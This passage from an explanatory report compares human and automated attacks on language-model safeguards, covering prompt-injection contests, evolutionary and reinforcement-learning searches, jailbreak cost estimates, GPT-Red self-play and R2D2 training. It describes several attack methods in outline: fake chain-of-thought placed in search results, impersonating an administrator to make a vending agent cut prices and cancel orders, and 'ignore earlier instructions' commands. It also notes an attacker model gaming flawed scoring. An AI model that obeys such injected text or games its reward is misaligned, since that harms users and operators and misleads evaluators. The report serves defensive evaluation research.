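Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues also replayed contest emails on later models, including GPT-5 and Meta SecAlign, which *Claudini*'s searches later defeated. SecAlign was trained to resist prompt injection, but it still sent the unauthorized message in 32% of the replays, so attacks that people wrote for two small models could transfer to a larger one with this training.

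In a different replay, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave 4,300 of the emails to SecAlign and to Llama 3.3 70B, the ordinary model on which SecAlign is based, and neither sent a message. The user had asked for a summary and a warning about anything suspicious, which probably made both models less likely to follow the injected instructions. The two replays may also have used different emails. The transfer rate therefore applies to a particular combination of attack, model and user request.

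A model could resist an attack without warning the user about it. Llama warned the user about 89.8% of the injections, but SecAlign did so for only 54.6%, a drawback for users who want to know about attacks. SecAlign's training may have taught it to disregard instructions in emails so thoroughly that it often failed to mention them.

The special training didn't help with the paired business emails either. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama sent an unrequested reply to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed authorization, and SecAlign to 88.2%. The rates for the neutral versions were nearly as high, at 49.8% and 85.1%, so most of these errors came from misjudging what the user had allowed, regardless of the claim. Yet both models had ignored all 4,300 contest emails.

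Resistance to old attacks is especially poor evidence of security if nobody has adapted those attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested another email assistant on which fixed attacks worked less than 1% of the time. They then ran a search that revised the claimed circumstances of each request, such as who was asking and with what permission, and it succeeded in 96.7% of cases.

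## People and automated search against the same safeguards

People and automated searches have both broken safeguards that resisted older attacks, but researchers have rarely compared the two on the same targets. Nasr and colleagues did so in October 2025 while testing 12 defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defense and succeeded on more than 90% of goals against most of the defenses.

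They didn't try every attack on every defense. For each one, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work:

| Kind of defense | Evolutionary search and people | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | RPO (also gradient-guided search) |
| Extra training | Meta-SecAlign | Circuit breakers, StruQ |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | None |
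| Hidden check | MELON | Data Sentinel |

A hidden check relies on something the attacker doesn't know. MELON, for example, runs the assistant a second time with a different request. If the assistant uses the same tools in the same way both times, it was probably following instructions in the outside text.

Nasr and colleagues tried a gradient-guided search against only one defense, RPO, where it succeeded on 96% of requests, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. They still consider gradient methods unreliable, because small changes in wording can shift a model's behavior unpredictably, and they recommend attacks that work directly on text. This single test provides little evidence about whether gradient methods are reliable.

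The broader comparison, between people and evolutionary search, covers prompt injection in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an assistant reads outside text and uses tools such as email.

### How the evolutionary search keeps, scores and varies prompts

In Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search, the language model that varies the prompts first reads a selection of earlier ones and their results.

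The search groups prompts by properties such as length and keeps the best in each group, so one successful style can't crowd out the rest. TAP keeps the top-scoring prompts whatever their style. Variety helps because different attacks can expose different weaknesses, as Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*.

A second language model comments on the target's response and grades it from 1 to 10 to help the search learn from failed prompts. Against filters, the search also receives the filter's confidence that the text is an attack.

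The table shows how many queries the search needed in its main tests, which covered more tasks than the comparison with people. Each search could use up to 800 queries. The ranges cover seven defenses, and each success rate is the share of scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Target | Success, no defense | Median queries, no defense | Success, defended | Median queries, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
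| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 13 | 71–99% | 14–46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 14 | 61–100% | 13–45 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 96% | 37 | 64–99% | 37–93 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 58 | 47–81% | 38–110 |

The medians leave out failed searches, which makes the harder targets look easier than they were. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the median was 73.5 queries, but only 47% of searches succeeded. If the failures counted, the median would be more than 800.

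Nasr and colleagues found that most searches stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries and that results varied greatly between runs. They expect several parallel runs to do better than one longer run. The hundreds of failed prompts after the plateau may be variations on a few ideas. If so, they are much weaker evidence of a strong defense than hundreds of distinct failed attacks would be.

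### The 29 scenarios

Nasr and colleagues collected human attacks through an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They had results from both the contest and the evolutionary search for 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defense.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best person who tried all 29 | 75% |
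| Evolutionary search, up to 800 queries | 69% |
| The other two people who tried all 29 | Less than 69% each |

The search's 69% is 20 of 29 scenarios. The best person's 75% doesn't match a whole number of scenarios, but the nearest is 22, so that person probably beat the search by a small lead of two scenarios. The search beat the only other people who tried all 29.

In the 100% figure, a scenario counts as broken if at least one person succeeded. When many people try, someone may succeed even if each person has only a small chance. The search, by contrast, had only one run per scenario.

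A fairer comparison would pool many runs of the search too. Three runs would break 97% of the scenarios if each run had an independent 69% chance on every scenario, but more runs wouldn't help if the search could never break the other nine. We can't tell from Nasr and colleagues' single runs which of these is closer to the truth.

Participants and the automated search also had different information. Participants could watch the assistant's reasoning and tool use but didn't know whether a defense was present, while the search received the filters' confidence scores. Participants also chose how much effort to spend on each scenario. They were more efficient than the search when measured by number of queries, and the best participant needed as few as 50, but this count leaves out the time people spent thinking between queries.

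Three of the contest's more detailed results seem to conflict with the perfect score. The success rate was 0.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON and against two settings of GPT-5 with the Protect AI filter. Rounding could hide a few successes among thousands of attempts. The contest also required the assistant to finish the user's own task, while the comparison with the search counted only whether it completed the attacker's task.

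### What the prizes did to the record

Participants earned 5,000 points for a success, minus one point for each token used, and the shortest successful prompt on each challenge won $200. They therefore had a reason to keep shortening a prompt after it first succeeded. A failure late in a participant's record may mean that the person had cut too much from a working prompt, not that they were still looking for one.

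This could make the human records especially useful for locating the boundary. If a prompt stops working when someone deletes a certain phrase, the versions before and after the deletion are nearly identical but fall on opposite sides of it. The same incentive to shorten prompts makes the number of attempts before the first success harder to interpret, because some people probably tried very short prompts first.

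It also makes the success rate per attempt a poor measure of a defense. The contest paired each defended challenge with an undefended one on the same task. Attempts succeeded more often with the defense in 17 of the 30 pairs and less often in 10. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the rate was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter that only blocks text can't make a model easier to attack, so people probably submitted different prompts in the two challenges, perhaps reusing ones that had already worked. MELON was the exception, with lower rates for five of six models.

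### What each search exposed

Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in the evolutionary search's prompts. The prompts used encodings, other languages, data formats and disguises such as fake system records, all of which researchers or internet users had already described.

Information about how a defense works helped the search. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without this information and 95% with it. The informed search soon found text that gave different instructions depending on the assistant's task, which defeats a check based on running two tasks. This adapted a familiar idea to a particular weakness in MELON.

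When reinforcement learning was used against Data Sentinel, scores stayed low until the attacker found a few prompts that partly worked, then rose quickly as it refined them. Scores rose smoothly against other defenses. Against StruQ, the attacker also learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, because models tend to echo repeated text. This exploited a flaw in the score and revealed little about the defense.

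People produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Nasr and colleagues sorted the automated search's attempts by strategy, but not these human attacks. The contest is therefore evidence that many people can break scenarios that one automated run can't, but it isn't evidence that they find different weaknesses. A later automated attacker, GPT-Red, has since outperformed people.

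### Conversations that lead to harmful answers

The 29 scenarios do not involve refusals of harmful content, but an older comparison does. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to attack versions of Llama 3 8B with extra defenses. Up to three people worked on each of 240 harmful requests, for at most 30 minutes each, and could talk with the model over several turns. Six automated attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, were limited to one turn.

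The table shows the share of requests on which each succeeded. LAT and DeRTa are two other methods for training models to resist attacks.

| Defense | People | Best automated attack | Any of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

The judging was stricter for people, so it doesn't explain the gap. A human jailbreak generally needed approval from the tester, a reviewer and GPT-4o, while an automated one needed approval from only GPT-4o and one reviewer.

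Li and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison between people and machines. The automated attacks used their default settings, and about 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. The results therefore combine the effects of human judgment and conversation.

Later results for circuit breakers suggest that the automated attacks of 2024 weren't searching very hard:

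| Attack on circuit breakers | Source | Requests broken |
|---|---|---|
| 200 generated suffixes per request | Kumar and colleagues | 2% |
| Any of six automated attacks | Li and colleagues | 8.3% |
| Model-guided search using target loss | Sabbaghi and colleagues | 44% |
| People, over several turns | Li and colleagues | 51.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | Nasr and colleagues | 100% |

These studies used different requests, judges and levels of access, so small differences between their results mean little. But those differences in method can't easily explain a range from 2% to 100% for one defense. The reinforcement-learning attacker could read a description of the defense and learn from 32 sessions of five attempts on each request. People outperformed automated attacks in 2024 at least partly because the automated attacks were weak.

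Conversation may matter in itself, because the model's earlier replies become part of its later input. Li and colleagues' testers reported that the circuit-breaker model produced gibberish when it detected harmful content, and that one such reply spoiled the rest of the conversation, so they had to go back or start again. They also found it hard to steer the conversation back after LAT had refused, but could often do so with DeRTa.

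A model's change from refusing to complying depends on the whole conversation, and the last message alone might be refused or answered quite differently. Li and colleagues published 2,912 prompts that testers wrote in 537 successful conversations, but they removed the model's replies, so readers can't find the turn at which the model complied. They also included no failed conversations.

Later work suggests that conversation helps an attacker even when the attacker is automated, though it does not fully isolate this effect. *MultiBreak* (2026) finds that automated conversations expose more failures than single prompts with the same harmful aims. But the single prompts all came from one attack method, and a stronger method might have narrowed the gap. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes a similar advantage for AutoAdv, an automated attacker that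 rephrases its request during a conversation.

Conversational attacks may not always need separate turns. *M2S* (2025) converts human conversations into single prompts and reports that this helps close the gap between conversational and single-prompt attacks. *MT-JailBench* (2026) adds that a conversational attack can succeed because of better prompts, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or a larger search budget. Most published methods combine these factors.

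Such results are even harder to compare because studies judge responses differently. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examines 76 studies and finds six ways of deciding whether a response is harmful. Only three of the studies used human annotators for this.

### Does automation beat manual work?

In a much larger set of records, automated attacks appear to succeed more often than manual ones. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a website with security challenges such as making a model reveal a secret. People solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used automation and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand.

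The "automated" label covers 347 cases of one person attacking one challenge, including 187 in which the person also worked by hand. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones.

Automation also involved far more attempts, averaging 472.5 compared with 8.0 for manual work. Mulla and colleagues describe these as averages per session, but they match the total number of attempts only if they are averages per person per challenge. On that reading, people who used automation made about 164,000 attempts and solved 241 challenges, or one for every 680 attempts. People working by hand made about 50,000 attempts and solved about 3,000 challenges, or one for every 17 attempts. Automation therefore had a higher success rate than manual work per challenge, but a lower one per attempt.

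Mulla and colleagues point out that people are more likely to automate hard challenges, but this explains little of the gap between automated and manual success rates. Weighting each challenge's manual success rate by how often people automated it gives about 48%, almost the same as the overall manual rate.

A more serious problem is that people who write programs to attack a challenge are probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor. The way sessions were labeled adds to this bias. Sessions with ten or fewer attempts generally counted as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so people who gave up quickly lowered the manual success rate.

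Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. But few people would write a program for a challenge they could solve by hand in two minutes, so the medians are for different kinds of challenge.

In one published example, a program succeeded on its 614th attempt after hundreds of small variations on a database query. In another, a person succeeded on the 12th attempt by presenting the request as a game. The program's record contains many more pairs of near-identical attempts, which could help locate the boundary, while the person's contains larger changes of approach. Mulla and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the contrast, so the examples can't show how common it is.

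### The price of a jailbreak

Attempts, minutes and success rates are hard to compare across attackers, but a cost in dollars seems to offer a common scale. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the nonprofit research organization FAR.AI, 2026) estimated this cost for four leading models in July 2026.

The researchers collected 67 known jailbreak techniques. A program chose 1,000 combinations of them at random, and an experienced tester chose 500. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

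| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Random selection needed about 16 combinations for each success against Grok and 56 against Gemini, while the expert needed 1.3 and 2.2. The costs in the table cover only the random search, not an expert's time or years of experience.

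Random and expert attacks did best in the same areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten model-area pairs. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on the same weak points more effective but didn't reveal new ones. But the expert had to use the same 67 techniques as the program, and so had little opportunity to find a different kind of weakness.

### How a cost estimate works

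The average cost is the total spent on random combinations divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they produced. Timm and colleagues also made a more detailed estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. This attacker gives each combination a quick test and then confirms the promising ones on more requests. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

$$C=c\,\bigl[K_1+s(K-K_1)\bigr]\times\frac{1}{w}\times d.$$

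Here $c$ is the price of one attempt, $K_1=8$ is the number of requests in the quick test, $s$ is the share of combinations that pass it, and $K=103$ is the number of requests needed for confirmation. The share that pass both tests is $w$, and $d$ raises the cost when the successful combinations are near-duplicates. If an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the quick test, 2% pass both and none are near-duplicates, the attacker would make 17.5 attempts per combination on average and try about 50 combinations, for a total of about $44.

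The choice of method can change how the areas rank by cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a cost of $24 for cyber threats, the cheapest area for Grok. The detailed estimate for the same area is $206, the most expensive of the four in which Grok failed. One likely reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were similar, which lowers the simple average but not the cost of finding the first one.

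The estimates also depend on the assumed attacker. Without the quick test, the detailed estimates for Grok and Gemini are roughly five to eleven times higher, although the models and their safeguards are the same.

The figure of more than $14,000 is a lower limit on the average cost of this kind of search, and a lucky attacker could spend much less. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would. At a rate of three in 1,000, an attacker would need 333 combinations on average, but would have a 26% chance of success within the first 100.

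The judge may also have missed some successes. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks overall, 33% in biology and 11.4% in cyber threats. If it missed a third of the successes of every biological jailbreak, even one that worked on every request would score about 67%, below the 75% required to count as universal. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. The misses can't have been spread evenly across jailbreaks, since an earlier version of Grok had ten universal ones in biology. Still, the result for biology is weaker evidence of strong safeguards than the same result would be for cyber threats.

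### What the price leaves out

A jailbreak that costs $100 could take 10,000 attempts at one cent each or 100 attempts at a dollar each. The safeguard in the first case fails much less often, although the cost is the same. If a company halved what it charges for a model, the estimated cost of a jailbreak would also halve, even if the model still refused the same prompts.

The estimate also assumes that the attacker tries combinations in random order and learns nothing from failures. It discards the information that makes a trajectory useful, such as which change caused a flip, how close the failed attempts came, and whether the model or a filter stopped them. Two models could have the same dollar estimate even if one has a single weakness that a developer could fix in a day and the other fails in many unrelated ways. The adjustment for near-duplicates captures only some of this difference.

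The price also doesn't include the risk of getting caught. Someone who sends thousands of requests about weapons may lose their account long before they run out of money, especially if the company looks for patterns across requests.

Attacks can also be measured by the time they take, which includes some of the attacker's thinking. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute broke every system they tried. Getting past safeguards against biological misuse took them about five hours, compared with ten minutes for some other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. These times depend on the testers' skill, just as the dollar figures depend on FAR.AI's toolkit.

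Timm and colleagues left out attacks that revise a prompt after seeing the target's response, because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the strongest safeguards, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the two models that resisted every combination.

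## GPT-Red: an attacker trained alongside its targets

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that resisted every combination in FAR.AI's test. OpenAI had already trained it on attacks from GPT-Red, a language model that revises each attack after seeing how its target responds. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red* how they trained this attacker through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which the attacker and its targets train against each other. GPT-Red trained much less on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, so most of its results concern whose instructions a model follows.

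### Edits within an attack and changes across training

One round of self-play works like this:

1. A program gives the defending model a task, such as searching the web for a user, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red writes a draft. The program inserts it in the one place the attacker controls, such as a single search result, and runs the defender from there.
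3. GPT-Red reads what happened and edits the draft. Depending on the task, it may see everything the defender did, the probabilities of its tokens and comments from a judge.
4. GPT-Red submits one final attack, and the program runs it against the defender. An attack that changes something a real attacker couldn't reach scores zero.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and also finishing the user's task, so it can't win by doing nothing.

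Neither model's weights change while steps 2 and 3 repeat within a single attack, so two drafts from the same attack face the same defender. If one succeeds and the other fails, the difference is evidence about the edit. Both models change between rounds. If a strategy that failed in one round succeeds many rounds later, the attacker may be using it better or the defender may have become weaker against it.

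Most attack records contain no repeated trials, but GPT-Red ran some to control for sampling noise in one session that Wallace and colleagues published. The defender had to report the first car brand in a message, and the attack tried to make it report the second. GPT-Red wrote a short program that sent five wordings of the attack five times each. Four wordings worked every time. The fifth made much the same claim with different markup and worked only once.

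### Sequential revision and independent attempts

Wallace and colleagues tested whether it is better to revise one attack repeatedly or to start afresh each time. The attacker was an internal model that doesn't refuse requests and had no special attack training. It wrote a lower-priority message to try to make the defender break a high-priority instruction. One version of the attacker made independent attempts, while the other made its attempts in sequence and could see the earlier results.

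The success rate, the share of tasks on which at least one attempt worked, rose with the number of queries for both versions. The sequential attacker had a higher rate at the same number of queries, and its lead grew as that number increased.

We would expect the lead to grow if failures carry useful information. Suppose each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success. At least one of ten attempts then succeeds about 65% of the time. If each failure instead raises the next attempt's chance by two percentage points, that figure rises to about 88%. After only two attempts, the two cases differ by less than two points.

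But an attacker can learn from a failure both that a draft didn't work and how the defender responded to it. The response can be much more useful, as another session published by Wallace and colleagues shows. GPT-Red discovered a secret four-digit PIN by dividing the possibilities into groups and finding out which group contained it. Guessing at random among the 10,000 possible PINs takes 10,000 tries on average if the attacker forgets each guess, and about 5,000 if it remembers the failed ones. An attacker that learns from each reply which half of the remaining numbers contains the PIN needs at most 14.

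The comparison of sequential and independent attempts doesn't separate these two sources of information. Some of the sequential attacker's lead may come from not repeating itself. Its tool could also return token probabilities and judges' comments, which an ordinary refusal doesn't include. Testing a third attacker that saw its earlier drafts but none of the results would show how much the defender's responses contributed.

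*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) similarly contrasts its multi-turn attacker with an earlier system, SEMA. SEMA wrote all the attacker's messages without seeing the defender's replies, while the new attacker reads each reply and can adapt to it.

Training further improved how the attacker used its query budget. With the same number of queries, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI built it from, and it also tended to make more queries. Better first drafts or better revisions could explain the higher success rate. A separate test suggests that GPT-Red is better at continuing after easy ideas run out. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, the two attackers made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Each attacker had three runs and could carry lessons from one task to the next.

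Failed drafts can also serve as training material. *CoER* (2026), an academic project that trains an attacker and defender together, starts by teaching the attacker to imitate entire successful sessions. These sessions include early attempts and later revisions, so the attacker can learn how to recover from a failure as well as what a finished attack looks like.

### From blunt commands to imitated reasoning

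Early in training, GPT-Red's attacks were blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions, or text presented as coming from a higher authority. More elaborate strategies emerged later. The most important one imitates the defender's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

In one example, GPT-Red placed fake reasoning inside a search result, after ordinary-looking content. The fake reasoning cited an invented policy and concluded that the defender should run a command. The defender treated this as reasoning it had already done and ran the command. Imitated reasoning is harder for a model to reject than an instruction that claims authority, because the decision appears to be the model's own and the model receives its reasoning and the search result as parts of the same text.

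In a smaller self-play experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker's success rate against one defender repeatedly dipped and recovered. They interpret each dip as the defender learning to resist the current strategy and each recovery as the attacker finding another. Their reading of the attacks supports this, but the defender could also have improved generally during a dip. Replaying the old attacks against copies of the defender saved before and after a dip would show whether it had learned to stop that strategy in particular.

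The success rate during self-play is also a poor measure of skill, because a rate of 50% could mean that both models are weak or that both are strong. To measure progress, Wallace and colleagues ran saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender, including the early ones, so the attacker had not forgotten how to beat older defenses. When they trained only the attacker and kept the defender fixed, the attacker became good at beating that defender but did worse against others.

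Self-play can also stall if the attacker always fails, the problem Burzyński and colleagues addressed with their curriculum. *Learning to Attack and Defend* trains its attacker alone for a period so that the defender doesn't dominate. GPT-Red began as a copy of a strong general model.

The order in which strategies appeared isn't a ranking of the defender's weaknesses. A language model can write a blunt command without further training, and while blunt commands still work, training does little to push the attacker toward other strategies. Imitated reasoning needs several parts that fit together, so it would probably appear later even if the defender had been vulnerable to it from the start.

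Human attackers found the same weakness in a contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025. False reasoning had the highest success rate of 27 strategies, at 4.3% of attempts. Telling the model to stop thinking critically worked almost as often (4.1%), as did promising rewards or threatening punishments (4.0%). Wallace and colleagues say that imitated reasoning was novel when their attacker independently discovered it. The contest suggests that the discovery was not specific to one training run.

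Some of the attacker's other discoveries exploited the scoring. When a rule banned symbols, one attack asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checking program counted as a violation. Another asked for data nested 50 levels deep, because a model that loses count of its brackets breaks a rule requiring valid output. The first attack succeeded through a judging error and the second through a limit on the model's ability, so neither shows that the model obeyed the wrong person. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a later version of these tasks with clearer grading that is harder to exploit.

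### Attacks that work on one model and fail on another

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* explains that earlier automated attackers often either reused known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. In Wallace and colleagues' early experiments with a single defender, the attacker also tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. Once one strategy reliably earns the reward, the attacker stops trying the alternatives that could lead it to other attacks.

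They then trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders whose weights stayed fixed. Afterward, they tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight, and many did not transfer well. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned to probe each model and adapt to its particular weaknesses.

Chance can make an attack look more specialized than it is. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when rerun on the same model. The right baseline for an attack's transfer rate is its success rate when rerun on its original target, not 100%. If an attack works on its original target only 60% of the time, a 50% success rate on another model shows very little specialization.

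The experiment also can't show how much the nine models have in common. GPT-Red was rewarded for beating the model it was attacking and got nothing extra if the same attack would have beaten the others, so its failure to produce a universal attack is weak evidence that none exists.

Dziemian and colleagues provide better evidence of shared weaknesses. They took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in their contest and ran them against 15 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44–81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable, never worked on Opus. They suggest that attacks on strong models exploit more fundamental weaknesses.

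Some of this asymmetry is just arithmetic. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of attacks that work on two models. The transfer rates in the two directions are

$$T_{A\to B}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|},\qquad T_{B\to A}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|B|}.$$

Both transfer rates have the same numerator, the number of attacks that work on both models, so they differ only because more attacks work on one model than on the other. If 20 of 1,000 attacks work on a strong model, 500 work on a weak one and 15 work on both, then 75% of the attacks that work on the strong model transfer to the weak one, but only 3% transfer in the other direction.

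To find out whether the models share weaknesses, we need to compare the 75% with the weak model's overall rate of 50%. In the contest data, attacks that had beaten one model were more likely than average to work on another. On Gemini 3 Pro, for example, at least 44% of the attacks that had beaten Opus worked, compared with 16% of all attacks. This evidence is limited because only 44 attacks had beaten Opus, and participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another.

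The models' boundaries therefore seem to overlap without being the same. Imitated reasoning, for example, worked on GPT, Claude and open-weight models, which suggests that they all have trouble telling their own reasoning from text they have read. But a particular attack of this kind transferred only 27% of the time, slightly less than the best strategies, perhaps because models write their reasoning in different formats. Attacks collected from other models can test for the common weakness, but finding the version that works on a new model may take a search against that model.

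### GPT-Red compared with people

In October 2025, people working together had outperformed an evolutionary search on the same 29 scenarios. Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announced the new system, reported that the system had outperformed people in a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' contest. With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%.

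GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote one attack without testing it, and much better when it could try drafts on the target. GPT-5.5 had not been trained as an attacker, so a considerable part of the improvement came from the chance to revise. The scenarios also differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so GPT-Red hadn't simply memorized how to solve them.

Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may think of situations or kinds of attack that it wouldn't. The copied contest couldn't test this because it fixed the scenario, the goal and where the attacker's text appeared.

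The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. In the original contest, the share of scenarios that at least one participant broke was lowest for Opus 4.5, at 35%. The 13% for GPT-5.1 therefore can't be the same measure. Wallace and colleagues call their measure an average attack success rate, so the figure may be an average over many people's attacks, including weak ones, whereas GPT-Red could test each attack thoroughly before submitting it. GPT-5.1 also joined the contest only for its last part, so people had less time to study it.

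GPT-Red also succeeded outside such contests. After practicing on a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It posed as a trusted administrator and got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. No human tried the same attack for comparison, but the result shows that an attack can transfer from a good simulation to the real system.

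### How well GPT-5.6 resists attack

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6 and then tested the new model in several ways. Wallace and colleagues report these results:

| Test | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copied contest, with GPT-Red attacking GPT-5.6 directly | Successful attempts | Under 4% |
| Strong or unfamiliar attacks withheld from training | Attacks resisted | Just over 50% to 89% |
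| People's attacks from the 2025 contest | Attacks resisted | 100% |
| Imitated reasoning in a user's message | Attacks resisted | 95.9%, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

GPT-Red's 84% success rate against GPT-5.1 in the contest can't be compared directly with its rate of under 4% against GPT-5.6, because the first counts scenarios and the second counts attempts. For the GPT-5.6 figure, OpenAI divided the number of successful attacks by the total number of queries to the defender, according to the system card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the exact rate for Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, as 3.77%. If each query independently had that chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 queries about 44% of the time. The real figure would be lower if the successes cluster in a few scenarios.

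OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red attacks withheld from its training. For one test set, it ranked the attacks by how often they worked, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also withheld one dataset from each kind of task, and all tasks in which an agent writes and runs code. Nearly half of the attacks in the hardest set still worked, so resistance to the attacks in training carried over only partly to others from the same attacker. This result doesn't estimate the failure rate in normal use, because the tests concentrate on unusually strong or unfamiliar attacks.

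The improvement was also largely confined to prompt injection. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's test of multi-turn jailbreaks. Learning to ignore instructions from the wrong source evidently did little to strengthen refusals of harmful requests, which is consistent with GPT-Red having trained mainly on injections.

Later tests with other people's attacks gave less favorable results. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported results on a new set of 1,130 human attacks that had worked on many models. The security company Gray Swan had built the test with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Within 15 attempts, an attacker would succeed 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.8% against GPT-5.5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and its own model did best, but the attacks came from contest participants.

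The almost unchanged rate from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't prove that training on GPT-Red's attacks was useless, because GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. But it does suggest that the large gains in OpenAI's own tests did not carry over fully. The three sizes of GPT-5.6 point the same way:

| Model | GPT-Red's hidden instructions, success per attempt | Gray Swan's human attacks, success within 15 attempts |
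|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The three models are nearly equal against GPT-Red, with Luna, the smallest, slightly ahead. Anyone choosing among them by that result would have picked Luna, even though it is by far the weakest against people's attacks. The two columns use different measures, so their percentages aren't comparable, and a model whose failures are spread over more scenarios will look worse in the second column.

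Sol's failures on Gray Swan's test cluster in certain scenarios, much as Heverin's flips clustered in certain requests. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, nearly twice the reported 20.0%.

OpenAI continued the same kind of training with its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's hidden instructions, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This time the outside test also showed a clear improvement. On a larger set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Other changes may explain part of that improvement, since Astra was a more capable model and Gray Swan tested a version with additional safeguards turned on.

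## What changes when a model is trained against a running search

GPT-Red's attacks kept changing as its targets learned to resist them. Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) is an earlier and much smaller version of the same idea that uses a GCG search as the attacker instead of a language model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both R2D2 and the collection of harmful requests named after the paper. Because R2D2 works on open-weight models, researchers can save copies of a model during training and examine what changed.

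### How R2D2 works

A full GCG attack took Mazeika and colleagues about 20 minutes per request, which is far too slow to repeat at every training step. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them a little at a time. Each training step works like this:

1. The program picks eight prompts from the pool and runs five GCG steps on each, against the model as it currently is.
2. It updates the model to make the attack's target opening less likely and a fixed refusal more likely.
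3. In the same update, it trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

Every 50 steps, the program also resets a fifth of the pool, so that the attacks stay varied. If $t$ is the target opening, $r$ the fixed refusal and $x$ an attack prompt, the model learns to minimize

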